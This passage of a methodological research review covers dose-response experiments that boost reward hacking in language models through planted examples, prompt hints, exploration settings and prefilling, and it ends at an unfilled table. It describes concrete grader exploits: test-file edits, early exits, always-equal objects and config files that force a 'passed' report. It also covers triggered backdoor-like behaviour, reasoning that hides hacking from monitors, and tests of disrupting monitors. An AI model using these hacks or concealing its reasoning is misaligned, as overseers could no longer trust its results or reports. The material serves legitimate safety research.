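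A higher initial rate should produce the earlier takeoff under any of the growth rules. The gap may last because a correct solution in Countdown-Code earns the same proxy reward as a hack, so hacking has an advantage only over honest attempts that fail. If hacking always earned more than the alternative, the rates should eventually meet.

Under replicator dynamics, hacks and correct solutions multiply by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between them stays constant while the failures disappear. If hacks start at a rate h and correct solutions at a rate g, the final hacking rate is h/(h + g). Suppose fine-tuning makes the initial hacking rate equal to the planted fraction, and the model solves 20% of the problems it attempts honestly. The final hacking rates for the three doses are then 21%, 36% and 56%. If the model solves only 1% of those problems, they are 84%, 92% and 96%. The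 final rates can therefore stay far apart across doses when the model is fairly good at the honest task, but nearly converge when it is bad at it.

The replicator calculation is too simple for real training. In it, correct solutions never become rarer, but in the runs with 1.2% hacks, Khalifa and colleagues saw the true reward of the two models that hacked most drop when hacking rose sharply. One reason may be that the same edit to the test works on every problem, while a model has to find each equation separately. Still, a researcher who sees a gap between doses should measure how well the models solve the task without hacking before concluding that they hack for different reasons.

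Khalifa and colleagues contrast their sweep with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found. The sweep alone can't show whether the fraction or the number of hacks matters, because the total was fixed at 2,000 examples and the number of hacks rose with the fraction, from 100 to 200 to 400. Comparing the 5% dataset with the original one is more useful. The original contained more hacks, about 190 against 100, but small models trained on it hacked much less, so the number of hacks can't explain the difference.

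Their explanation is that small models need a higher concentration of hacks. This is possible, but the smallest model in the poisoning experiments had only 0.6 billion parameters and learned from 250 documents in several million. The presence of a trigger may matter more than size. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward the mix of answers it has seen for each kind of prompt. In the poisoning experiments, every prompt with the trigger has a planted answer, however many clean examples surround it. The model only has to see enough of them to learn the connection. In Countdown-Code, no phrase marks the prompts that lead to hacks, so hacks and honest solutions compete as answers to the same kind of prompt, and the rate to reproduce is roughly the fraction itself. (The difficulty of a problem might act as a weak trigger, since o4-mini hacked when it could not find a solution.)

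Training length is another possible explanation. Over five passes, a model trained on the original dataset received about 4,900 updates, compared with 625 for one trained on a smaller dataset. It also saw eight times as many honest solutions. The extra practice could have left the small models with less to gain from hacking. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the same 100 hacks, vary the number of honest solutions from 400 to 15,000, and repeat examples in the smaller datasets so that every model gets the same number of updates.

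### Planted examples may change the kind of hack

The hacking rate doesn't show which trick a model uses. Khalifa and colleagues sorted two models' hacks by type. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to hack only after fine-tuning on the data with 1.2% hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without any planted examples.

The two models cheated in different ways. The 7B model edited the test file in at least 99.96% of its hacks, nearly always so that the check accepted any expression. The 3B model never edited the test file. It changed the target number in every hack, and in about 7% it also changed the numbers it had to use. On one problem, both models failed to make 57 out of 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model rewrote the checking function to return "True" for any expression, while the 3B model found an expression equal to 175 and made 175 the new target.

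The 7B model's trick matches its training data, in which o4-mini cheated by, for example, changing the checking logic or returning a hard-coded "True". So the 7B model may have copied the form of its hack from the planted examples, and without them its hacking might have taken the other form, as in the 3B model. If so, planting examples makes a rare behavior frequent and also determines which of several possible behaviors becomes frequent, as in the race between memorized exits and searching.

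Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also affected the two models differently. The 7B model hacked in 96.3% of its attempts at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and in 85.0% at temperature 1. The 3B model hacked in about 60% at both settings. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning makes a model settle on a single form of response.

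This comparison cannot establish that planting caused the difference. The models differ in size, and the researchers trained all the weights of the 3B model but only a small set of added weights (an adapter) in the 7B model. Perhaps any 7B model that learned to hack would target the test file. The obvious control would be a 7B model of the same kind that hacks without planted examples, but this model did not learn to hack without them. The comparison also includes only one dose per model, so it cannot show whether one trick replaces the other as the dose changes.

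Researchers could test this with the 3B model because it hacks at the natural dose. They could plant test-file hacks in 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of its fine-tuning data, then count how many of its later hacks change the target and how many change the test. If planting only raises the hacking rate, nearly all hacks should still change the target. If the share of test-file hacks rises with the dose, the boosted model is using another strategy, even if its total hacking rate increases smoothly.

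### A curve that rises and falls

So far, clean examples have either made little difference or diluted the planted behavior, but they can also be necessary for it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a set of planted examples had no visible effect alone but produced a strong backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German continued number sequences for a user named Michael. The same model without that instruction continued sequences for users with other names or no name. The sequences contained no German words, but a model can pass on a trait to another model that started from the same weights, even through apparently unrelated data. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these sequences and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

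The model never answered in German after training on only 5,000 planted lists written for Michael. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 planted lists alone for equally many steps still gave 0%, so the additional steps did not cause the increase. Training on twenty times as many planted lists without clean data gave at most 4.0%.

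The researchers then fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the fraction that were planted. The rate of German answers to prompts with Michael was 0% with no planted lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were planted, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the rate also rose and then fell, but it was only 36.7% when 30% of the lists were planted and peaked when 35% were, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

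In an image classifier, adding clean data barely changed the trained behavior but made it generalize much more widely. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them 7. The training data also contained clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had correct labels and no patch. With 500 patched digits and no clean images of 0 to 4, the classifier labeled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, with the same number of training steps. In both cases, the classifier labeled almost all patched 0s to 4s as 7, so a researcher who measured only the trained behavior would have missed the increase in generalization.

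The version with reward hacking is closer to the coding model. Clarke and colleagues used a collection of small tasks in which the assistant games a stated criterion, for example by filling a definition with technical keywords because the score is the share of such words. In each planted example, a system prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. This technique, called inoculation prompting, openly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model will associate the behavior with the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the collection, with a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant. Every dataset had 970 examples.

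A judge model then scored answers to general questions unrelated to these tasks. Under the training prompt, the model trained only on reward hacking gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Reducing the share of reward-hacking examples from 100% to 20% more than doubled the trained model's rate under that prompt, to 15.7%. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, the model trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time.

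The increase is modest, and each figure averages three runs of one small model. The researchers reported each run at the training epoch (one pass through the data) with the most misalignment under the training prompt. This selection can inflate all the rates a little, and models trained only on clean examples had a rate of 5.4%. The inflation is too small to explain the rise to 15.7%, but it may explain part of the difference between 6.7% and the untrained model's 4.3%.

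### One learning rule, three curves

Clarke and colleagues explain the reversal with ridge regression, which fits weights to data while penalizing large weights. Each example has up to two features, the task (continuing a number sequence, say) and the trigger (the name Michael). Planted examples have both features and show the trait, while clean examples have only the task and don't show the trait. How much of the trait the fit attributes to the trigger matters because an ordinary chat prompt may contain the trigger but not the task.

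Let the full trait have size 1, and let T and M be the parts that the fit assigns to the task and to Michael. With n_p planted and n_c clean examples, the fit makes the following sum as small as possible:

n_p(1 − T − M)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·M²

The first term is the error on the planted examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The number *q* measures how similar the clean tasks are to the planted ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. The last two terms are the penalty. The task affects the network much more strongly than a name does, so a smaller weight is enough to attribute the trait to the task. This makes *a* much smaller than *c*.

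At the minimum, changing T or M slightly makes no difference to the sum. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

c·M = n_p(1 − T − M) = (a + q·n_c)·T

and solving for M, which the researchers call L, gives their formula:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The term c/n_p is large when there are too few planted examples. The term c/(a + q·n_c) is large when there are too few clean examples of the same kind, because nothing then prevents the model from learning the trait as part of the task.

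Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With q = 1 and 30,000 examples in total, a planted fraction of 1% gives 300 planted and 29,700 clean examples, so L = 1/(1 + 5 + 0.05), or about 0.17. At 30%, L = 1/(1 + 0.17 + 0.07), or about 0.81. At 100%, L = 1/(1 + 0.05 + 30), or about 0.03. The curve rises and then falls even though the learning rule is the same at every dose.

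Fixing the total is only one of the three ways to change the fraction. The next table applies the same formula to all three.

| Planted fraction | L with 30,000 examples in total | L with 5,000 planted examples and varying clean data | L with 25,000 clean examples and varying planted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
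| 90% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 | not possible |

As the planted fraction grows, L rises and then falls in the first design, only falls in the second, and only rises in the third. A researcher who plotted L against the fraction without saying what else changed could report any of these three curves as the dose-response curve of the same behavior.

The formula also helps reconcile the poisoning experiments with Countdown-Code. With plenty of clean data of the same kind, the last term almost vanishes and L depends only on the number of planted examples. For 5,000 planted examples, increasing the clean examples from 25,000 to 100,000 raises L only from 0.74 to 0.76. This resembles the near-constant number in the poisoning experiments, which always included counterparts without the trigger. If no trigger separates the planted examples from the clean ones, M drops out of the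 sum, and the fit gives T = n_p/(n_p + q·n_c + a). When the tasks are similar and a is small, T is close to the planted fraction, so the fraction matters, as it seems to in Countdown-Code. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation directly.

Models trained at different doses can end up with different mechanisms even when the learning rule is the same. In the regression, the model trained only on planted examples ties the trait to the task, while the model trained on the mixture ties it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found signs of this inside two of their number-list models. They measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations in the direction that a German system prompt shifts them. In a model trained on 100,000 planted lists alone, which did not answer in German for any name, the shift was small, at 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. In a model trained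 on 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean lists, it was 600 for Michael, and the shift for other names was almost entirely in other directions. So the reversal in the curve accompanied a difference in what the models had learned, though both had learned it by the same process.

### Where the formula fails

Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis, and some of their own results contradict it. Under the formula, planted examples alone should never transmit much of the trait, however many there are. But another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 planted lists without clean data, and with 200,000 it did so every time. When the researchers varied the planted fraction of 100,000 lists instead of 30,000, Gemma still answered in German 74.0% of the time when every list was planted, in a single run. The return to zero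 at a fraction of 100% therefore depends on dataset size.

In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the researchers measured a rate of 70% with 4,743 planted and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. This conflicts with the formula, which also implies that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the effect. With the researchers' illustrative constants, L would have risen from 0.75 to 0.98.

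The position of the peak is also hard to reconcile with the formula. For a fixed total, the formula puts the peak at a planted fraction of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for q = 1. A peak at 30% requires a q of about 0.18, even though the clean prompts in the German experiment differed from the planted ones in little but the name. The peak moved between repetitions, so the discrepancy may be noise, but the constants were never fitted to the data, and the formula matches only the shape of the curve.

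The formula also omits batches. With 500 planted lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German in up to 24% of cases when there were 25,000 clean lists, but in at most 2% when there were 200,000. At that size, only about one batch in three contained a planted list. So even with a fixed number of planted examples, adding clean data first strengthened the effect and later weakened it. The regression also cannot represent the effect of the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

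### Keeping the contrast constant

Diluting planted examples changes both how often the model sees them and what it can contrast them with. To vary only the frequency, a researcher has to hold the contrast constant. One way, based on the Llama runs in the poisoning experiments, is to pair each planted example with one close counterpart that lacks the behavior and use unrelated data for the rest. The researcher can then lower the dose by replacing some of these pairs with unrelated data, keeping the total amount of data and the number of updates the same.

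Data that provide no contrast in one experiment may provide some in another, so what counts as unrelated needs checking. Clarke and colleagues kept reward hacking at 20% of the data and replaced the clean examples with one of four public datasets in each run. The misalignment rate under the training prompt fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with math word problems. All four runs had the same dose, but only the one with math word problems fell below the 6.7% rate of the model trained only on reward hacking. In the German experiment, by contrast, replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate to 0%.

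The contrast can also come from features that the researcher did not intend as a trigger. Suppose one model wrote the planted cheating examples and another wrote the honest ones, and only the planted prompts begin with the words "Complete this function". The fine-tuned model could learn to cheat after those words. Its cheating rate on such prompts might rise and fall with the planted fraction, while its rate on all other prompts stayed at one in a thousand. To detect this, the researcher should test every model with and without the features peculiar to the planted prompts. If the extra cheating appears only with them, the curve describes a habit that the planted data created, and extrapolating it to a fraction of zero will not predict the original model's cheating, which never depended on those words.

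## Varying hint strength and exploration settings

A researcher can also boost cheating without planting examples of it. Describing the exploit in the prompt makes the model try it more often, which gives reinforcement learning attempts to reward. Changing the settings that control how widely the model explores can have the same effect. Both methods are easy to vary, but they change more than how often the model cheats.

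### Hints have an order but no unit

For the coding model, the doses might be:

- no hint;
- a vague remark that the tests are not always reliable;
- a description in English of how an early exit produces a pass;
- the code for the early exit;
- the code, with an instruction to use it.

Each hint is more explicit than the one before, but by an unknown amount. If researchers number the hints 0 to 4 and plot the cheating rate against those numbers, the slope has no meaning, and a jump may disappear if they add a hint between two levels. It helps to measure how often the untrained model cheats under each hint and plot the results against the log-odds of that rate. This puts hints on the same scale as other boosts that raise the initial rate.

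The hints still differ in content. The vague remark lets the model know that a flaw exists, the description gives it a method, and the code gives it text to copy. The instruction changes what cheating means, because a model that cheats on request is obeying its user. The original model, which cheats once in a thousand attempts, gets none of this information or permission.

Even the ranking of hints by how soon the behavior takes off can differ between models. When Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver", a model with 1 billion parameters and no system prompt began to use the word heavily at step 64. It did so at step 51 when the prompt permitted it to optimize for any scoring pattern, and at step 41 when the prompt banned writing about metals or metallic colors, perhaps because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them. In a model with 3 billion parameters,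 the word again took off earlier with the ban than with no system prompt, but with the permission it did not take off within 100 steps.

An explicit request to cheat also affects some models more than others. After EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B on exploits, both found about 35% of unfamiliar exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without the request, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how often models follow a hint about earning reward. Researchers should therefore write several versions of each hint, so that they don't mistake the effect of one particular wording for an effect of explicitness.

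### A hint can become a condition for the behavior

If every training prompt contains a hint, the model may learn to cheat only when the hint is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a broader version of this problem in *Conditional misalignment*. They call misalignment conditional if it appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a similar educational request, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, averaged over seven seeds. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

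A test prompt can act as a hint without repeating the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did with the training prompt, and often did even with a prompt that told them never to adopt an unexpected character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives a suppressed behavior more strongly if it produces internal activations similar to the training prompt's. Similarity in activations predicted the strength of this effect better than similarity in wording, so a researcher cannot tell just by reading a test prompt whether it acts as a hint.

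If a behavior depends on a particular prompt, testing without that prompt can hide the entire dose-response curve. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data and varied the fraction of code. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every fraction up to 90%. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

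Average misalignment rose steadily with the fraction of insecure code, but on some individual questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate fraction, and on others it appeared abruptly above a threshold. In a check with six models trained at each of three fractions, the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that hints in reinforcement learning create conditions of the same strength. Two changes that bring fine-tuning closer to reinforcement learning weakened the effect. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the exact training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included their reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%, though training on the same answers without the reasoning also reduced it, to 6.3%.

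As with the accidental triggers in planted data, the researcher should test every boosted model with and without its hint. The rate without the hint is the one that matters for the natural dose.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

Golechha and colleagues tried both hints and invented documents on four open models, Olmo 7B and 32B and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. They used competitive programming problems that these models rarely solve, in an environment with three working hacks. A program can exit before the tests check its output, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

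In the hint experiments, the system prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them, so hacking also meant disobeying an instruction. The researchers varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behavior, and all four models learned to hack under most settings.

The document experiments began by training the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the hacks, followed by reinforcement learning without a hint. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. A configuration mistake also produced runs that combined documents and hints, in which all four models hacked.

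So the documents were not simply a weaker dose of the hint, though they did teach the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, the trained models almost never used the hacks unless a prompt encouraged them. The contrast between the model families could also arise because the Olmo models started from checkpoints without any chat training, while OpenAI had already fully trained the GPT-OSS models.

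GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack with neither hints nor documents when Yudelson and Ivanov trained it in more varied coding environments and changed the mix of tasks during training to encourage exploration. They found almost no broader misalignment, but their environments and training methods differed too much from the Institute's for this result to serve as the zero-hint point on the Institute's curve.

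Golechha and colleagues scored misalignment with a set of tests, including one for disrupting a monitoring system and one for framing a colleague. The next table gives their published results for individual runs. The runs with hints alone are the ones they picked out as the most misaligned.

| Boost | Model | KL penalty | Overall score | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
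| Hints | Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Hints | Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Hints | Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Hints | GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 0 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 0 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two seeds of Olmo 7B differ by 26 percentage points in how often they frame a colleague, enough to create a false break in a sweep with one run per dose.

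The documents also raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misalignment in a boosted model may come from the documents and not from learning to hack. Among the controls trained with the hacks disabled, the one for Olmo 7B also drifted slightly toward misalignment. The content of the documents matters too, since Hu and colleagues found that some documents about reward hacking make the hacking less common.

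Golechha and colleagues came closest to a dose-response design with a sweep on Olmo 32B that combined several hint styles with KL penalties of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1. Detailed English hints and low penalties led to hacking most consistently. The most misaligned run had an overall score of 8.6% and used a hint labeled "sutl", presumably the subtle one, with no penalty. The second scored 4.9% with a code hint and no penalty, and the third scored 4.4% with the "sutl" hint and a penalty of 0.1.

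The researchers worried that code hints only teach the model to copy, because language models contain induction circuits, which find an earlier passage resembling the current one and repeat what came next. They concluded that English hints work better than code hints for producing emergent misalignment.

The published scores only partly support this. The subtle hint produced more misalignment than the code hint at the same penalty. But if "sutl" means subtle, no detailed English hint made the top three, so every run with one scored at most 4.4%, below the code hint. A separate run of Olmo 32B with a detailed English hint and no penalty scored 6.4%, so differences of a few points between single runs are too small to distinguish the hint styles. A more direct test of copying would be to give the exit code in the hint unusual variable names and check whether they appear in the model's hacks.

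### What exploration settings change

Exploration settings determine how much a model varies its attempts and how quickly a rare success can become common. They affect every behavior at once. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature sampling, entropy bonuses and rewards for novelty among the main ways to encourage exploration. Group size, the upper clipping bound and the KL penalty also affect exploration.

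Temperature is the simplest exploration setting. Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the coding model starts down the path to an early exit 1% of the time, and that an honest solution takes 300 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the rate of starting an early exit to 4.5% and the chance of a fatal mistake to 1% per token. The share of honest attempts that succeed then falls from 74% to 5%, while a five-token exit line still comes out right 95% of the time. The share of rewarded rollouts that cheat therefore rises from about 1% to nearly half, mostly because honest attempts now fail.

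An entropy bonus changes the training objective instead of the sampling. The entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ π(a)·log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of token a and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The training objective gains a term α·H, and α is the dose.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain why this can go wrong in language models. The vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, almost all of them unsuitable at any given point, and the bonus raises their probability too. If a fraction ε of the probability goes to unsuitable tokens at each step, a response of length L avoids them all with probability (1 − ε)^L. In their experiments on number puzzles like those in Countdown-Code, small bonuses improved accuracy when responses could have at most 32 tokens, but even the smallest no longer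 helped at 512. A bonus of 0.01 at that length cut accuracy by 64 percentage points, to about zero. A dose-response curve can therefore change direction when only the allowed response length changes.

The useful range of α is also narrow. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy exploded at step 40 when α was 0.005, but not when it was 0.001. In a sweep that included both values, every readout might jump only because the model had stopped producing coherent text.

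A novelty bonus rewards outputs that are unusual for the model. *CDE* (2025) warns that such a bonus can encourage strange, low-quality responses, and caps it at a fraction of the original reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes rewarding outcomes that are new during training from rewarding variety within a batch. Either version could change the mix of hacks, because once early exits are common, they get a smaller bonus than an unfamiliar hack.

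Larger groups make it more likely that a rare hack appears among the rollouts for a problem, but their effect is not always in one direction. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group leads to an update but contains no example of some rare rewarded behavior. If μ is the rate of all rewarded rollouts, τ the rate of the rare kind, and N the group size, the probability is

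(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the group contains none of the rare kind. The other two terms remove groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, because GRPO learns nothing from them.

The formula was written for rare correct solutions, but it also applies to a hack that the grader accepts. If the coding model solves problems honestly 20% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the probability that a group produces an update but contains no cheating is 32% for groups of 2, 83% for groups of 16, 53% for groups of 64, and 8% for groups of 256. These updates reinforce honest solutions and can make cheating less likely. Enlarging the groups could therefore suppress a rare hack at first and promote it later, with no change in how the model cheats.

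The upper clipping bound limits how far each round of training on a batch of rollouts can raise a token's probability. Once the probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε, a rewarded token contributes no further gradient in that round. If no round overshoots the bound, raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% takes at least about 22 rounds with ε = 0.2 and about 16 with ε = 0.28. The bound affects rare tokens most, because a token already at 90% can never grow by 20%.

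Clipping also makes the model's outputs less varied in general. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that entropy fell throughout training with a bound of 0.2 but began to rise when the researchers increased the bound, and that 0.28 was enough to prevent entropy from collapsing. A small change in the dose can therefore determine whether the model's outputs become more or less varied overall.

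The KL penalty works against exploration, so a lower penalty is a higher dose. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. In an idealized case with only cheating and honest responses, the divergence is

p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

and its slope with respect to p is logit(p) − logit(p₀). If cheating earns Δ more reward than honesty, training stops changing the rate when

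logit(p) = logit(p₀) + Δ/β

For p₀ = 0.1% and Δ = 1, the final rate is 96% with β = 0.1 but only 13% with β = 0.2. An unchanged mechanism can therefore also produce a sharp threshold as β varies. (These values of β are not comparable with those in the Institute's runs, where GRPO rescales the rewards.) Researchers also cannot assume that equal values of β are equal doses across experiments, because according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), widely used training libraries contain incorrect ways of computing the penalty's gradient.

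These settings also complicate the comparison between hints and documents. Golechha and colleagues increased the group size and the upper clipping bound in the document experiments because the models needed more exploration to find the hacks. The two sets of runs therefore differ in exploration as well as in the information the models had.

### Equal hacking rates, different reasoning

Golechha and colleagues also compared two Olmo models with similar hacking rates, one trained with a KL penalty of 0.02 and one without. The model trained without the penalty mostly discussed the hack in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model trained with the penalty often wrote as if it were solving the problem but then hacked. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it does not match what the model does.

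The researchers had only one run at each setting and did not claim that the penalty was the cause. They later trained Olmo 32B with three seeds per setting, and its reasoning was again consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. Applying the penalty to the final answer but not the reasoning roughly halved unfaithfulness in Olmo.

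One explanation is that the penalty changes only the wording. The original model would rarely write about hacking a test, so the penalty discourages such sentences even if the computation behind the hack is the same. Alternatively, the model trained with the penalty may have memorized the hacks and no longer need to reason about them, which would be a different mechanism at the same hacking rate.

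The misalignment scores could help decide between the two, since a change in wording alone should not affect how the model behaves elsewhere. In the later runs, models with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of the others, which suggests a deeper difference. But in the earlier hint experiments, Olmo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. Golechha and colleagues caution that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't write down its goals.

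Pressure on a model's reasoning can make it more or less faithful. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that penalizing long responses made two small models more faithful, roughly in proportion to how much shorter their reasoning became. The effect therefore depends on the kind of penalty, and a researcher who uses a penalty as a dose should measure faithfulness at every setting.

### A hint measured in words

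EleutherAI has tested a form of hint whose dose can be measured in words. In this method, called prefilling, the researchers supply the first N words of the model's reasoning from a text that leads toward an exploit, then let the model continue. N can be any whole number, and N = 0 is the natural dose.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on exploits with no reasoning attached. They then let the donor reason and used the openings of its reasoning as prefills for the model under study. They were fine-tuning that model on other exploits, and they tested copies saved at different steps. At the first step, it exploited 0.029% of problems without a prefill, 4.1% with a prefill of either 5 or 10 words, 13.1% with 45 words, and 18.6% with 100.

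Word count doesn't measure content, though, since the sixth word might be "the" or "bypass". The source of the text also matters, since 100 words of exploit reasoning written by Claude led to exploits only 0.9% of the time.

The method also offers a way to estimate the rate at N = 0 when it is too low to count directly. Importance sampling draws attempts from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution. With m attempts, the estimate is

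(1/m) · Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the studied model would write prefill yᵢ by itself, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the donor would.

Suppose the donor opens with "Maybe we can trick the grader" 20% of the time, and the studied model does so once in 10,000 attempts. Each such opening has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If 20 of 100 prefills use this opening and 10 of them lead to exploits, the estimate is 10 × 0.0005/100, or 0.005%. This is correct for exploits that begin this way, since the model writes the opening 0.01% of the time and then exploits in half of those cases.

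Now suppose the model also begins 30% of its attempts with "First, read the input", and that 0.1% of these end in an exploit by accident. These accidental exploits add 0.03 percentage points to the true rate, six times as much as the deliberate ones. If the donor uses this opening once in 1,000 attempts, 100 prefills will probably not include it, and the estimate will stay at 0.005%. In the rare case that such a prefill appears and leads to an exploit, its weight of 300 pushes the estimate above 300%. The estimates would average to the true rate over endless repetitions, but almost all of them are too low.

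EleutherAI's results follow this pattern, as the next table shows.

| Training step | Measured exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The estimates were too low by a factor of about 60 to 100,000 in the first 15 steps and became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to count.

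The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used its slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. With the earliest checkpoints, this method ranked a type that later exceeded 10% above one that didn't in 90% of pairs. With slightly later checkpoints, it did so in every pair. However, the test had only 16 cases, and it was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The models also learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the method remains untested on hacks that emerge in reinforcement learning.

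The estimates were apparently low because the prefill boosted a different mechanism from the one behind most early exploits. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind unprompted exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At step 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at step 44. Most of the early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that fooled the grader. A prefill about tricking the grader makes deliberate exploits more common, so the resulting curve describes deliberate exploits, which were only a small part of the natural rate. A word search can miss intentions that the model doesn't write down, but a researcher who extrapolated from the prefilled attempts would have underestimated how often the early model exploited the grader and probably misjudged why.

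## Comparing generalization and suppression across doses

Two models can cheat equally often for different reasons, so a researcher also has to look at where else each model misbehaves and what stops the cheating. The researcher can measure both from behavior alone. If boosting left the mechanism unchanged, models from different doses should match on both measures when they cheat at the same rate.

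### From an average to a profile

To measure generalization, the researcher gives every model the same tests, starting with tasks like those in training and moving to less similar ones. For the coding model, the closest test is a set of new programming problems with the same faulty grader. In another test, the researcher repairs the flaw behind the early exit but leaves a different one. In the less similar tests, the model writes essays scored by counting keywords, then reports on its own work, and finally responds to ordinary requests for advice, which have no score to game. The rates of misbehavior on these tests make up the model's generalization profile.

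The next table gives invented profiles for two versions of the coding model, each saved when it was cheating in 40% of its attempts.

| Test | 2% planted examples | 20% planted examples |
|---|---|---|
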